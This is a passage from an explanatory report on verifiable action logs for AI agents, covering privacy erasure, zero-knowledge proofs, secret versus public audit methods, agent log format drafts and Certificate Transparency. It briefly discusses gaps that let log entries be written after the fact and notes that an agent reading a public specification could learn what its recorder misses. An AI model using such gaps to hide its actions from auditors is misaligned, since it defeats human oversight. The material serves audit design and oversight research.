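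Clearing the content columns may not remove all the personal data from a record. The hashes of the content remain, so someone who can guess a short message can confirm the guess after the gateway has erased it. Outcomes can also contain personal data, because the gateway logs a reason for each decision, such as the role that lacked permission or the path of a file it refused to open. If that path included a patient's name, the name would remain in the reason after the gateway cleared the content columns.

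Kodathala calls the method crypto-erasure, a term that usually refers to destroying the key to encrypted data. Destroying the key makes every copy unreadable at once, including forgotten backups. But aiAuthZ encrypts all its content under one master key, which it cannot destroy without losing everything, so it deletes the encrypted content instead. Anyone with that key could still read an old backup of the database. The Agent Flight Recorder has a similar problem, because deleting the key to event 212 achieves nothing if the operator can recalculate it from the master secret. Independent keys are therefore better for erasure as well as for court orders.

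The operator also has to decide whether to keep the salt. If the software company erases a message but keeps its salt, and the manufacturer has its own copy of the message, the expert can still confirm that the copy is genuine. If the company destroys the salt too, nobody can link the hash to the message again. Destroying the salt protects privacy better but also destroys the evidence, so the timing of an erasure matters. An entry that records when the redaction happened lets a court see whether it came before or after the complaint.

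### Is the remaining hash still personal data?

The EDPB published the final version of its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) in July 2026, after a draft in 2025. The guidelines cover ledgers that many parties copy and nobody can easily edit. They directly cover an operator that deposits roots on a public ledger, and much of their reasoning also applies to any append-only log.

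The board accepts three ways of avoiding readable personal data on a ledger, and describes what remains after erasure in each case:

- *Encryption.* Encrypted personal data are still personal data. Once the operator deletes the key, nobody can read them, unless someone has already leaked the key or later breaks the encryption. The board warns that even perfectly implemented encryption will become obsolete if the ledger lasts indefinitely.
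- *Salted or keyed hashes.* The hash is itself personal data, and the GDPR also applies to the original that the operator keeps elsewhere. After the operator deletes the salt or key, the hash should no longer be linkable to the original, provided that the salt was good and never leaked.
- *Perfectly hiding commitments.* In these, every possible content could have produced the published value with some choice of random number, so even unlimited computing power cannot reveal which one did. Once the operator deletes the original and the random number, what remains on the ledger is useless.

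In the third method, a commitment that hides its content perfectly cannot also be perfectly safe against forgery. The common versions rely on a mathematical problem that quantum computers may one day solve. A log that must serve as evidence in 30 years may therefore need a second, conventional hash, which brings back the weaknesses of the first two methods.

An operator cannot excuse itself by saying that its log is technically impossible to change. The EDPB reports that it rejected public consultation comments arguing that a blockchain's permanence overrides the GDPR, and that it declined to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant. El Derecho's *El Comité Europeo de Protección de Datos aprueba las Directrices* reads the final text as accepting that destroying keys, or deleting data stored off the ledger, can make an entry irreversibly anonymous to third parties.

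The software company has to treat a salted hash as personal data for as long as it holds the salt or the original. It is less clear whether the hash is personal data for a witness who only ever receives the hash. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in *EDPS v SRB*, that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for everyone. EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) builds on that ruling. According to Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* (2026), the draft allows the same data to be anonymous for a recipient and personal for whoever holds the key, and its test is whether the likelihood of identification is "insignificant in reality". By that test, a salted hash would usually be anonymous to an independent witness.

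The draft makes an exception that could affect companies that run logs for others. According to Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026), a processor, meaning a firm that handles data on someone else's instructions, must adopt that party's point of view on whether the data is personal. A log service working for the software company would then hold personal data, while an independent witness with the same 32 bytes would not. The article describes this reasoning as hard to follow, and the board is taking comments until 30 October 2026.

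The draft also offers three tests, listed in Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* (2026). Data count as anonymous if no record isolates one individual, nobody can link two records about the same person, and nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference from a record. A plain hash of a phone number fails the second test, because the same number gives the same hash in every log. A freshly salted hash passes on its own. In an action log, however, it appears with a time, a tool and perhaps a user's identifier, and those may fail the tests even if the hash does not.

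Legislation may not settle the point soon. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding the recipient's perspective to the GDPR's definition of personal data. The board and the EU's data-protection supervisor strongly opposed the change in February 2026, as Mondaq's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* records. The member states' compromise text has reportedly dropped it.

### What leaks when all the content is hidden

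In RFC 9943, Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a transparency service can protect confidentiality by keeping only hashes. They warn that someone who compares what the service holds with data in neighbouring systems may still work out the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its software.

Action logs reveal more, because agents act more often than companies release software. The Agent Flight Recorder leaves tool names and times unencrypted. From those alone, a competitor could notice that the manufacturer's agent had called a tool for screening foreign suppliers 60 times in a week, after a year of never using it.

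Even though the public ledger holds only roots, it still reveals information. Each deposit includes the operator's address, a batch number and a time. If every batch holds the same number of events, the gap between two deposits shows how fast the agent was working. Over a year, anyone could see its busiest days and the day it stopped working. The length of an encrypted message is also close to that of the original, so an email with an attachment is easy to tell from a one-word approval. And if an operator uses a separate address for each customer, identifying the addresses reveals who its customers are. The EDPB notes that wallet addresses, event logs and other traces on a ledger can be personal data when they help to identify someone.

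Operators can hide most of this, but each method has a drawback. Depositing at fixed intervals conceals the agent's pace but leaves records unprotected until the next deposit, however busy the agent is. Padding every record to the same length and adding dummy records conceals size and volume but uses more storage. Encrypting the names of tools conceals what the agent was doing, but the details that would help a competitor are often the same ones an investigator needs to decide which records to read. The manufacturer's expert could no longer spot in the list a call that changed a supplier's details on the Monday of the payment, and ask to read that record.

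### Proving that no payment exceeded the limit

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove to a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose the manufacturer's contract limits each payment to $50,000, and the software company wants to prove it kept to the limit without showing the amounts.

The log must hold each amount in a suitable form. A common choice is the Pedersen commitment:

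C = g<sup>v</sup> h<sup>r</sup>

Here v is the amount in cents, r is a secret random number, and g and h are public values in a mathematical system where multiplying is easy but recovering an exponent is not feasible. The random number hides the amount perfectly, in the sense described above. The proof for one payment then goes as follows:

1. The verifier divides g<sup>5,000,000</sup> by C. The result is a commitment to 5,000,000 − v, the amount left under the limit in cents. The verifier can do this without knowing v. For the disputed payment of $48,000, the hidden difference is 200,000.
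2. The software company writes the difference as 23 binary digits, which is enough for any number up to 8,388,607, and commits to each digit separately.
3. It proves that each of the 23 commitments contains a 0 or a 1, without revealing which.
4. The verifier combines the 23 commitments, giving each the weight of its binary place, and checks that they add up to the difference from step 1.

If the payment had been over the limit, the difference would be negative. Exponents in this system wrap around, like the hours on a clock, at a number of about 77 digits. A difference of minus one, for example, would become a positive number too large for 23 binary digits, so the company could not complete the proof. A second proof of the same kind shows that the amount is not negative.

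Each such proof covers one payment. To prove that the rule holds across the log, the company has to show that every record up to the witnessed root either is not a payment or comes with a valid proof, because otherwise it could leave out a payment that broke the limit. Even then, the proof cannot cover a payment that never reached the log.

For a simple rule like this, the proofs are small. Bulletproofs, a method from 2018 that compresses the digit-by-digit argument, needs under 700 bytes for a 64-digit binary number and about 1.3 kilobytes for 1,024 such numbers together, although more numbers still take longer to verify. Proofs take much more work when the log was not designed for them. If it contains only SHA-256 hashes of whole records, the company has to prove that it carried out every step of the hash calculation correctly on a record it isn't showing. Bindschaedler and colleagues mention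 proofs that an event took place and complied with a policy, but leave them to future work, so the work needed for a log like theirs remains unmeasured.

Compliance with rules about language is even harder to prove. To prove that no email contained confidential advice, the company would need a program that recognises such advice, probably a language model, and proof that it had run the program correctly on every email. zkGPT, a proof system presented at USENIX Security 2025, took just under 25 seconds to prove one run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. aiAuthZ applies its rules to readable tool calls in at most 0.03 milliseconds. The two figures measure different work, since those rules are far simpler than a language model, but they show why an operator might accept proofs for numerical limits but not for judgements about text.

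The EDPB added a reference to zero-knowledge proofs in its final blockchain guidelines. It says they help reduce risks to individuals, but insists that operators test them carefully and combine them with other safeguards.

### A checking program in protected hardware

A checking program can also read the whole log inside a protected environment like the one TRACE uses. The software company loads the encrypted log and its keys. The program checks the records against the witnessed root, applies the rule, and releases only a signed verdict. The expert compares the processor's attestation with the published code that both sides accepted.

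Running the check inside attested hardware works with existing SHA-256 logs and any rule a programmer can write, including one that uses a language model, and it runs at close to ordinary speed. But it has the weaknesses of hardware attestation, including the risk of a physical attack if the software company owns the machine. A zero-knowledge proof requires no trust in anyone's hardware. A regulator with hundreds of complicated rules might reasonably prefer the hardware, run at a site the operator does not control, and keep zero-knowledge proofs for the few numerical limits that matter most.

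Both methods protect the log only if someone limits the number of questions. If the manufacturer can choose the payment threshold and ask as often as it likes, it can ask whether any payment exceeded $25,000, then ask about $37,500 or $12,500 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. After 23 yes-or-no answers, it knows the largest payment in the log to the cent, which is a trade secret.

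### Looking for what nobody thought to ask

The proof about the $50,000 limit would succeed in the invoice dispute. The fraudulent payment was for $48,000. It would also be useless, because the dispute turns on the changed bank details, and the rule does not mention them. Every method of checking a hidden record has some version of this problem, since an opponent has to know what to request:

| Method | What the opponent has to specify | What may escape them |
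|---|---|---|
| Salted fields | The fields that matter | A closed field that changes the meaning of an open one |
| Per-record keys | The records that matter | An unrequested record, such as the change of bank details |
| Redactable signatures | Which removed parts to contest | Anything the holder removed that looks irrelevant from outside |
| Erasure | Nothing, if it happened before the dispute | The content, permanently |
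| Zero-knowledge proof | An exact rule | Any misconduct that obeys the rule |
| Program in protected hardware | A program that both sides accept | Anything the program does not report |

Protected hardware is the most flexible of these, because an expert with a new suspicion can write a new program and run it on the same log. The operator still has to agree to each program, and the expert has to write it without seeing the data. Investigators often find the decisive fact by reading the entries around an event and noticing something odd, and it is difficult to specify in advance what that will be.

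The expert can recover some of this freedom by choosing records at random after the operator has deposited the root. The operator cannot then prepare the sample or change what is in it. If 50 of 1,000 records are false, opening fewer than 60 gives the expert a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling therefore works well against habitual misconduct but badly against a single fraudulent payment. The expert would have to open 950 of the 1,000 records to have the same chance of finding one particular record.

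## Does publishing the verification method help people cheat it?

The manufacturer's expert can test the software company's log because the methods for doing so are public. The administrator who changed record 3 and whoever forged the invoice can read the same methods. Knowing how SHA-256 works does not help anyone forge a record that matches Monday's hash, but auditors also use checks that would stop working if the people being audited could read them.

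### The case for publication

Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). One is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Another is that users can change the key whenever they like. He reasoned that many officers use an army's cipher for years, so the enemy will eventually learn how it works, and that an army can replace a key overnight but not a whole system. Cryptographers now say more generally that a method should stay sound even when the opponent knows everything except the key.

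*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists open design as one of eight principles for protecting computers. If a design doesn't depend on secrecy, many reviewers can examine it without weakening it, and sceptical users can decide for themselves whether it is good enough for their purpose. Nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed design secret anyway. For action logs, the sceptical user matters most, because if the method were secret, the manufacturer would have to take the software company's word for the result.

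### The case for secrecy

A bank's fraud filter holds back payments that look unusual. The person making a payment controls most of what the filter measures, such as the amount, the time and the recipient. A thief who knew the filter's limits could easily stay within them. Honest customers would gain little from reading the rules, because they don't plan their payments around them. The bank cannot replace a leaked rule as easily as a leaked key, since it needs data on recent fraud to write a new rule.

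US tax law protects a secret of this kind. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses a formula, the Discriminant Function System, to score each return for how likely an audit is to change the tax due. The IRS publicly explains the formula's purpose but does not publish the formula itself, which it derives from audits of randomly chosen returns. In 1979 a federal appeals court, in *Long v. IRS*, sided with two people who had requested data from those audits. Congress responded in 1981 by amending section 6103 of the tax code so that no law requires the IRS to disclose its selection standards, or the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would "seriously impair" tax enforcement.

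### Altered records and suspicious behaviour

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different things. A verification method tests whether anyone has altered a record, and it should work even against people who have studied it. Secrecy matters more for detection rules, which pick out behaviour that deserves a closer look and work partly because their targets have not read them. The manufacturer can publish how its expert tests record 3 while keeping private which payments its fraud software holds for review.

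Kerckhoffs distinguished a cipher that a few people use for a brief exchange from one that an army uses indefinitely, and he set his requirements for the army's. A fraud threshold that five analysts know and can change every month is closer to a key than to a cipher system, while a record format that thousands of programs implement is closer to the system.

Some rules are easy to misclassify. A requirement that a person approve every payment over $10,000 is a rule of conduct, which the operator has to know in order to obey, though it can be mistaken for a detection threshold. An auditor's choice of which records to open has to stay secret until the operator has deposited the root, even though it looks like part of the verification method. A secret step inside the verification method would be the worst arrangement, because an honest operator could not contest a log's rejection for undisclosed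 reasons.

### Police radios with a secret cipher

TETRA is a radio standard that the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted in 1995. According to Midnight Blue's *TETRA:BURST*, police forces, armies, and power grid and railway operators use it in more than 100 countries. ETSI published the protocol, which governs how radios connect and exchange messages, but gave the encryption algorithms only to companies that signed a confidentiality agreement. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) extracted the algorithms from a Motorola radio and presented the first in-depth public analysis in *All cops are broadcasting*.

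They found five weaknesses, two of them critical. One critical weakness was in TEA1, the cipher for commercial users. Sellers advertised an 80-bit key, which has about 10<sup>24</sup> possible values, but a hidden step in the cipher reduced it to 32 bits, or 4.3 billion values. The researchers could find a key in about a minute. In Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI committee responsible, said that export rules had required the weaker key and that 32 bits was probably enough 25 years earlier. Midnight Blue, the researchers' firm, answered such claims by running the attack on a laptop from 1998.

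The weakness stayed out of public view for 28 years, but this does not show how long such a flaw takes to find, because the designers had put it there. The customers did not know about it, though ETSI told Zetter that the radio makers did.

Secrecy probably did not keep the cipher from the most capable attackers. The slides for Midnight Blue's *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (2023) note that many manufacturers around the world had the specifications, so the strongest adversaries probably had them too, through a local manufacturer or by theft. Computer Weekly, citing *Wired*, reported that the TEA1 weakness may have been an open secret in some circles for years. ETSI said it knew of no attacks on working networks, but attackers who only listen and decrypt leave no trace.

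The other critical flaw is harder for supporters of publication to explain. TETRA radios encrypt messages using the network's time, which the network broadcasts without proof of origin. An attacker can exploit this whichever of the four ciphers is in use. Murgatroyd pointed out that this flaw was in the public protocol. He said the same of every flaw except TEA1's, although Midnight Blue places one of the others in the secret authentication algorithm. Anyone could have read the flawed part since the 1990s, but nobody had publicly reported the problem.

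Midnight Blue's explanation is that the secret ciphers kept researchers away from the whole system. This is plausible because its three researchers sent a detailed preliminary warning only 13 months after they began work. If Midnight Blue is right, publishing only part of a design may bring very little of the scrutiny that publishing all of it would.

ETSI (2023) at first denied that TEA1 contained a backdoor and pointed to software patches and three new algorithms. ETSI kept those algorithms secret too, which Murgatroyd said governments had strongly recommended. When Zetter asked whether ETSI could decide by itself to publish them, Murgatroyd said that it could and that he didn't know why it hadn't. In November, ETSI (2023) announced that its committee had reached full consensus to publish all the algorithms that encrypt TETRA's radio link, and invited academics to review them. Zetter reported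 in *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms* that customers and some ETSI members had criticised the secrecy.

ETSI's remedy for TEA1 was to add end-to-end encryption, a further layer that vendors supply (statement reprinted in Critical Communications Review, 2023). iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms* reports that the same researchers examined that layer because users now depended on it, and found that one version cut a 128-bit key to 56 bits.

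Even when a method is public, researchers can delay announcing new flaws in it. Midnight Blue first contacted the Dutch cyber-security centre in December 2021 and told the public in July 2023, which gave network owners 19 months to prepare. It has not released its attack code.

### A camera that signed a false history

C2PA is an open standard for signed records of an image's origin and edits. Anyone can read the standard, and free programs can check an image's record. In late August 2025, Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera through a software update. Within two weeks, a photographer, Adam Horshack, showed that in multiple-exposure mode the camera could sign an image containing a picture it had not taken. Nikon suspended the signing service within days and revoked all of the service's certificates later in September.

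The flaw was in Nikon's closed software, not in the standard. The signature was valid but the history was false. An AI action log would have the same problem if its recorder wrote "approved" without waiting for an answer. Openness mainly helped people prove the flaw. Horshack needed only a camera and a public checker, and others could confirm that the checker accepted his image. The TETRA researchers, by contrast, first had to extract secret algorithms from a radio.

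The revocation also hurt honest photographers, because the signatures on their pictures were no longer trusted. A company whose signing key is stolen can sometimes keep trusting signatures made before the theft. Nikon could not do this, because the camera had been able to sign false histories since the first day of the service.

Comparing two weeks with 28 years makes publication look better than it is. Nikon's flaw was much easier to find, and flaws in public code can also go unnoticed for decades. Shellshock, a serious flaw in the widely used program Bash, dated from 1989 but wasn't reported until 2014. Publication lets outsiders look for flaws but doesn't make them do so. TETRA supports only the narrower claim that secrecy can leave customers unaware of a weakness without reliably keeping it from attackers.

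### What outsiders changed in the Agent Audit Trail

Sharif published the first version of the Agent Audit Trail on 29 March 2026. Six weeks later Cowper (2026), in *IETF Agent Audit Trail*, pointed out a serious gap. An agent could finish all its work, write the whole log afterwards and still comply with the draft. The second version, published on 19 August, describes this gap in almost the same words as Cowper. It thanks independent programmers who had built production software on the first version but does not name them, so we can only infer that Cowper influenced the revision.

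| Gap in the first version | Addition in the second | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The operator could write every entry after the event | A required label for whether an entry came before, during or after the action; refusals need an entry beforehand | The recorder supplies the label |
| Nobody had to say who wrote the log | A field that names any recorder other than the agent; a separate recorder recommended at higher trust levels | The operator may own the recorder |
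| A refusal needed no reason | Nine standard reason codes | Optional |
| Someone could replay an old request or record | A random value that must not repeat within a session | Optional |
| The recorder's own clock was the only source for the time | A field for a timestamp from an outside authority | Optional |
| After erasure, nothing showed which content had existed | A hash of the full content, computed before redaction | No salt, so outsiders can test guesses |
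| The operator could hold every copy of the log | Advice to have someone else run a second, append-only copy | Advice only |

The most important change is the rule on timing, and the draft's example breaks it. The entry for a sanctions check is labelled as written before the action, but it records that the check took 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known until the check had finished. Under Sharif's draft, validators test the label only for refusals and for decisions passed to a person, so they would accept this entry. Any reader can find the contradiction, because the draft is public.

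The comments also had a commercial slant. Cowper's article promotes a rival product, AgenticRail, and lists early recording, replay protection and reason codes among that product's advantages. The draft's second version added all three. Cowper did not mention the draft's unsalted hashes, and the second version added another. The article also wrongly says that the draft doesn't cover how long operators should keep records, although the first version has a section on it. The second version also added a passage that misdescribes ISO/IEC 24970. Outside comments can improve a format, but commenters may concentrate on the problems that their own products solve.

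Testing by other programmers finds a different kind of fault. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) describes another log format for agents. Independent testers at an IETF event found three ambiguities in its rules for building a Merkle tree. Sato clarified these in the fourth revision and corrected a worse problem in the fifth. Whenever a level of the tree had an odd number of hashes, the old method duplicated the last one. A log of three records therefore had the same root as a log with the third record repeated, so one payment could pass for two. Bitcoin's developers had dealt with a flaw of this kind in 2012, and it still got into the new draft, but Sato could correct it before the format became a standard.

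### What everyone learns about the gaps

Publishing a format also lets people see what it does not record. Sahu states that operators cannot use Action Receipts to claim that a log shows everything an agent did. A dishonest operator's customers learn more from this warning than the operator does, because the operator runs the recorder and already knows what it misses.

Outside criminals, or an agent that can read the specification online, may still learn something useful. An operator can limit this by publishing the format but not its own configuration. Outsiders would then know that the format has a field for tool calls, but only the operator and its auditor would know which tools are connected to the recorder.

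Knowing the gaps in a verification method is much less useful when someone else independently records the same events. Americans know that banks report interest and dividends to the IRS, but knowing this doesn't help them hide the income. The IRS estimates that taxpayers misreport about 6% of income that others report but don't withhold tax from. It puts the figure at about 55% for income with little or no outside reporting, even though it keeps its audit formula secret.

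An auditor can also make random, unannounced checks. Suppose the manufacturer's auditor picks one day in 20 and compares every payment on that day with the bank's records. The method and the rate can be public as long as the dates stay secret. Like opening records at random, this is weak against a single fraud, because an operator that hides a payment on one day has a 95% chance of escaping. Getting caught would have to cost more than $960,000 to make hiding one payment of $48,000 unprofitable on average.

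The operator may suspect that the auditor chose the dates to embarrass it, and the manufacturer may suspect that the auditor chose easy ones. To answer both, the auditor can publish a salted hash of the dates in January, then reveal the dates and the salt in December to prove that it kept to its original choice.

Detection rules need scrutiny too, because a secret rule can be unfair as well as ineffective. The IRS gave researchers access to confidential tax data, and *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.7 times as often as others. The researchers inferred race from names and addresses because the IRS did not record it. The commissioner acknowledged the disparity that year. The IRS did not have to publish its formula for outsiders to find this serious fault in how it chose returns.

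The reviewers have to be independent enough for sceptics to believe them. When the TETRA researchers noticed an odd component in another of the ciphers, TEA3, Murgatroyd asked British government cryptographers, who told him it was not a weakness. Zetter replied that a government would say so even if it were one. Gregor Leander, a university cryptographer with no evident interest in the result, then examined the component and reached nearly the same conclusion, calling it poorly designed but, as far as his team could tell, not exploitable.

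Reviewers also need permission to publish what they find. Zetter suggested that ETSI let outside experts study the secret algorithms and, once ETSI had been given time to fix any problems, publish their findings but not the algorithms. Murgatroyd saw nothing wrong with the idea on that condition. A regulator could review an operator's fraud rules on the same terms, though disputes over secret source code in criminal trials show that a defendant may need more than a reviewer's summary. The operator could also deposit a salted hash of each version of its rules with a witness. A court could then confirm which rules were in force on the day of a disputed payment, and the hash would reveal nothing about the rules to thieves.

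## What happened when internet security moved to public logs?

The companies that secure websites publish both their verification method and the records it checks, whereas the IRS keeps its audit formula secret and ETSI kept its ciphers secret for decades. The published records are certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular name, such as example.com. A certificate authority checks who controls the name and signs the statement. Browsers trust dozens of authorities, and almost any of them can issue a certificate for any site, so one careless or hacked authority puts every site at risk.

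### An authority that could not count its certificates

In the summer of 2011 an intruder took over the servers of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, counted 531 false certificates, for names including Google, Skype and the CIA. DigiNotar noticed the first 128 on 19 July and revoked them, but ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip* criticises it for not promptly telling its customers or the authorities. In August, computers at about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran, encountered a false Google certificate that let somebody read their users' email. The public learned of the attack only after Chrome showed an Iranian user a warning.

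DigiNotar's own records could not show how many false certificates existed, because the Google certificate's serial number was missing from them and somebody had deleted parts of the log files on several servers. The investigators therefore monitored the requests that browsers send to check whether a certificate has been revoked. They looked for serial numbers that DigiNotar had never recorded, and had its server answer "revoked" to all of those requests. The final report, completed in 2012 after DigiNotar had gone bankrupt, still concluded that some false certificates might remain unidentified, according to Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers* (2012).

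### One certificate, from request to browser

Three Google engineers proposed a remedy. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, described public, append-only logs of certificates and hoped that browsers would eventually refuse any certificate that was not in one. The IETF published the design as RFC 6962. Suppose the manufacturer in the invoice dispute wants a certificate for suppliers.example.com:

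1. The manufacturer asks a certificate authority, which checks that it controls the name.
2. The authority signs a *precertificate*, which has the same contents plus a marker that makes browsers reject it, and sends it to several logs. Signing a precertificate for the wrong party counts as issuing the certificate itself.
3. Each log checks that the precertificate comes from an authority on its published list, which keeps out spam. It returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed period, traditionally 24 hours.
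4. The authority copies the timestamps into the final certificate, and the manufacturer installs it on its server.
5. A supplier visits the site. The browser checks the authority's signature, then checks the timestamps against the keys of the logs it approves. Chrome and Safari require two timestamps for a certificate valid for up to 180 days and three for a longer one.
6. By the deadline, each log adds the entry to its Merkle tree and signs the new root. Anyone can now read the entry.

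In step 5, the browser accepts the log's promise without checking that the log has kept it. Laurie and his co-authors wanted browsers to connect without waiting for a log, so somebody else has to check afterwards. RFC 9943 doesn't allow such promises, because its services issue a receipt only after adding the entry.

The refusal in step 5 addresses the completeness problem that undermined DigiNotar's own records. An intruder can still sign a false certificate and keep it out of every log, but a browser that enforces the rule will reject it. To be accepted, the certificate needs timestamps, and the operator of any log that issues one has promised to publish the certificate.

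Few authorities logged their certificates voluntarily. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues, 2018) collected the entries from every trusted log and found that logging stayed relatively weak even after Google announced in 2016 that Chrome would require it. Google then moved the deadline to April 2018, and the large authorities' entries jumped in the last weeks before it. Firefox did not enforce logging on desktop computers until February 2025. Authorities could still issue unlogged certificates for uses other than browsing, but DigiCert, itself an authority, told customers that Chrome's rules required authorities to log all such certificates by 15 June 2026.

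*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), published as RFC 9162, formally replaced RFC 6962, but the industry never adopted the new version. Log operators kept the old protocol and later moved to a different one that the browsers had agreed to accept.

### Who reads the logs, and what they have found

Reading a log involves two jobs. The first is to check the log itself by recomputing its roots and comparing them with the signed ones. Specialist firms and Google do this. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a program that checks whether each log is available, stays consistent and includes the certificates its operator promised to include. The second job is to look for certificates that should not exist. Only the owner of a domain name can do this reliably, because only the owner knows which certificates it requested. Most owners leave the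 searching to a service that emails them about new entries.

In September 2015, Google found in the logs a precertificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it as a test. Further searches showed that Symantec had issued a total of 187 certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. Google then required Symantec to log all its certificates and later removed Symantec's authorities from Chrome.

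A more recent case involved 1.1.1.1, the address of a service that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs to look up website names. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian authority, issued twelve certificates for the address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Zhang (2025), rather than Cloudflare, drew attention to them by posting *Incident Report* to a public mailing list on 3 September, and Fina had revoked all of them by the next day. Fina said it had made them for internal tests and destroyed the keys. Cloudflare could not verify this but found no sign of misuse.

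Cloudflare runs its own logs and sells a service that warns customers about such certificates, yet it took more than 18 months to learn of the first one. Its software did not send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. It had also left alerts off for some of its names, because it had too many for staff to review every new certificate by hand. Its staff then misjudged two private warnings before they saw Zhang's. Cloudflare called the detection lucky. Most programs that look up names don't require certificates to be logged, and Chrome, Firefox and Apple's software did not trust Fina, although Microsoft's did. Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs, and they would still have worked in software that trusted Fina and did not check for timestamps.

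### Logs that broke their own rules

Since about 2016, Andrew Ayer has run a service that monitors the logs. His *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which ended the log. In six cases, a log issued timestamps for certificates and then never added them. In four, a log signed roots that contradicted each other. Only one failure came from a security compromise. Ayer found that innocent mistakes caused most of the damage, although the system's designers had prepared for malicious logs.

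*Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (Topletz, 2017) explains one of these. During an outage at Amazon, a log belonging to the company Venafi automatically restored itself from a backup and signed a root that didn't match earlier ones. No certificate was lost, but there is no mathematical way to tell a bad backup from an operator rewriting the log's history. *Google Aviator incident under investigation* reports that Google's log Aviator missed its deadline in five consecutive runs because it had accepted certificates faster than it could add them.

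The smallest fault on Ayer's list was a single flipped bit in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log. On 30 June 2021 his monitor computed a root from the log's first 65,569,149 entries, and it did not match the root DigiCert had signed. agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) describes how Ayer traced the fault to one entry. He flipped each bit of that entry's hash in turn until the result fitted the tree. A hardware fault or a cosmic ray had probably changed the bit before DigiCert signed the root. DigiCert could not repair the log, and browsers retired it. A repair would have required either an entry that produced the wrong hash or a second root for the same number of entries.

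Visitors to websites noticed nothing, because each certificate also carried a timestamp from at least one other log. A retired log's old timestamps still count towards the required number, provided that another timestamp comes from a log the browser currently approves. *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) applied this rule when another DigiCert log suffered unrecoverable errors. Nikon's photographers had no such backup when Nikon revoked its certificates. An operator that deposits an action log's roots with only one witness also has no backup. If the operator's own log then fails a check after a disk error, its opponent in a dispute will say that the operator tampered with the log.

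### Running the logs in 2025 and 2026

The original log design became too expensive to run. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, reports that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, was paying nearly a million dollars a year in cloud costs for its logs. It was issuing more certificates in a day than had existed in 2013. Each log kept six months of certificates in a database of 7 to 10 terabytes, and outsiders who tried to copy one could overload it. Operators limited downloads in response, which made the logs slower to check.

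The replacement, the Static CT API, stores the tree as ordinary files of 256 hashes or certificates each. Any cheap file store can hold them, and readers can copy them without any computation by the log. The log also holds each submission until it has added the certificate, so it can no longer accept a certificate and then fail to add it. Let's Encrypt planned to shut down its old logs at the end of February 2026. In November 2025, *Discussion* (DeBlasio, 2025) proposed on behalf of the Chrome team to stop requiring every certificate to include a timestamp from an old-style log.

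The new logs still fail, but their operators publicly report even small faults. *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th* (Valsorda, 2026) describes how a log rejected most submissions for 30 minutes after traffic rose from about 20 a second to between 100 and 400, but lost none that it had accepted. Operators also take a log offline once all its certificates have expired. Valsorda announced such a closure in January 2026, in *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, and offered the archive for download. Ayer pointed out the same day that Chrome still listed the log as usable. A website certificate rarely matters after it expires, but people may dispute a payment years later, so an action log needs long-term storage, which certificate logs mostly lack.

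The next design would make logging part of issuing a certificate. Signatures that can resist quantum computers are about 40 times the size of current ones, and browsers receive several for every site. Under Google's plan, an authority would sign one root for up to millions of certificates and give each site a short proof that its certificate is included, according to The Hacker News' *Google Develops Merkle Tree Certificates to Enable Quantum-Resistant HTTPS in Chrome* (2026). Ahmed notes in *Google is rolling out quantum-resistant HTTPS certificates in Chrome* that an authority could not then issue a certificate outside a public log. Google and Cloudflare are testing about 1,000 of these certificates, and Google plans to finalise the rules for admitting further authorities in the third quarter of 2027. In September 2026, Cloudflare's *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle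 Tree Certificates* announced an authority that will issue them at scale.

### What the names give away

Servers have always shown their certificates to every visitor, but before the logs existed, an outsider had to know a server's name to find its certificate. Now, if the manufacturer gets a certificate for merger-data.example.com, anyone can read that name in the logs within minutes, even if the company has told nobody the address.

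In April 2018, Scheitle and colleagues tested who was reading the logs. They created 11 subdomains with random 12-character names that nobody could guess, and revealed them only by obtaining certificates, which put the names in the logs. A computer has to look up a site's name before contacting it, and the researchers ran the server that answered these lookups. The first lookups came between 73 seconds and just over three minutes after a name appeared in a log. For nine of the names, somebody tried to open the website within about two hours.

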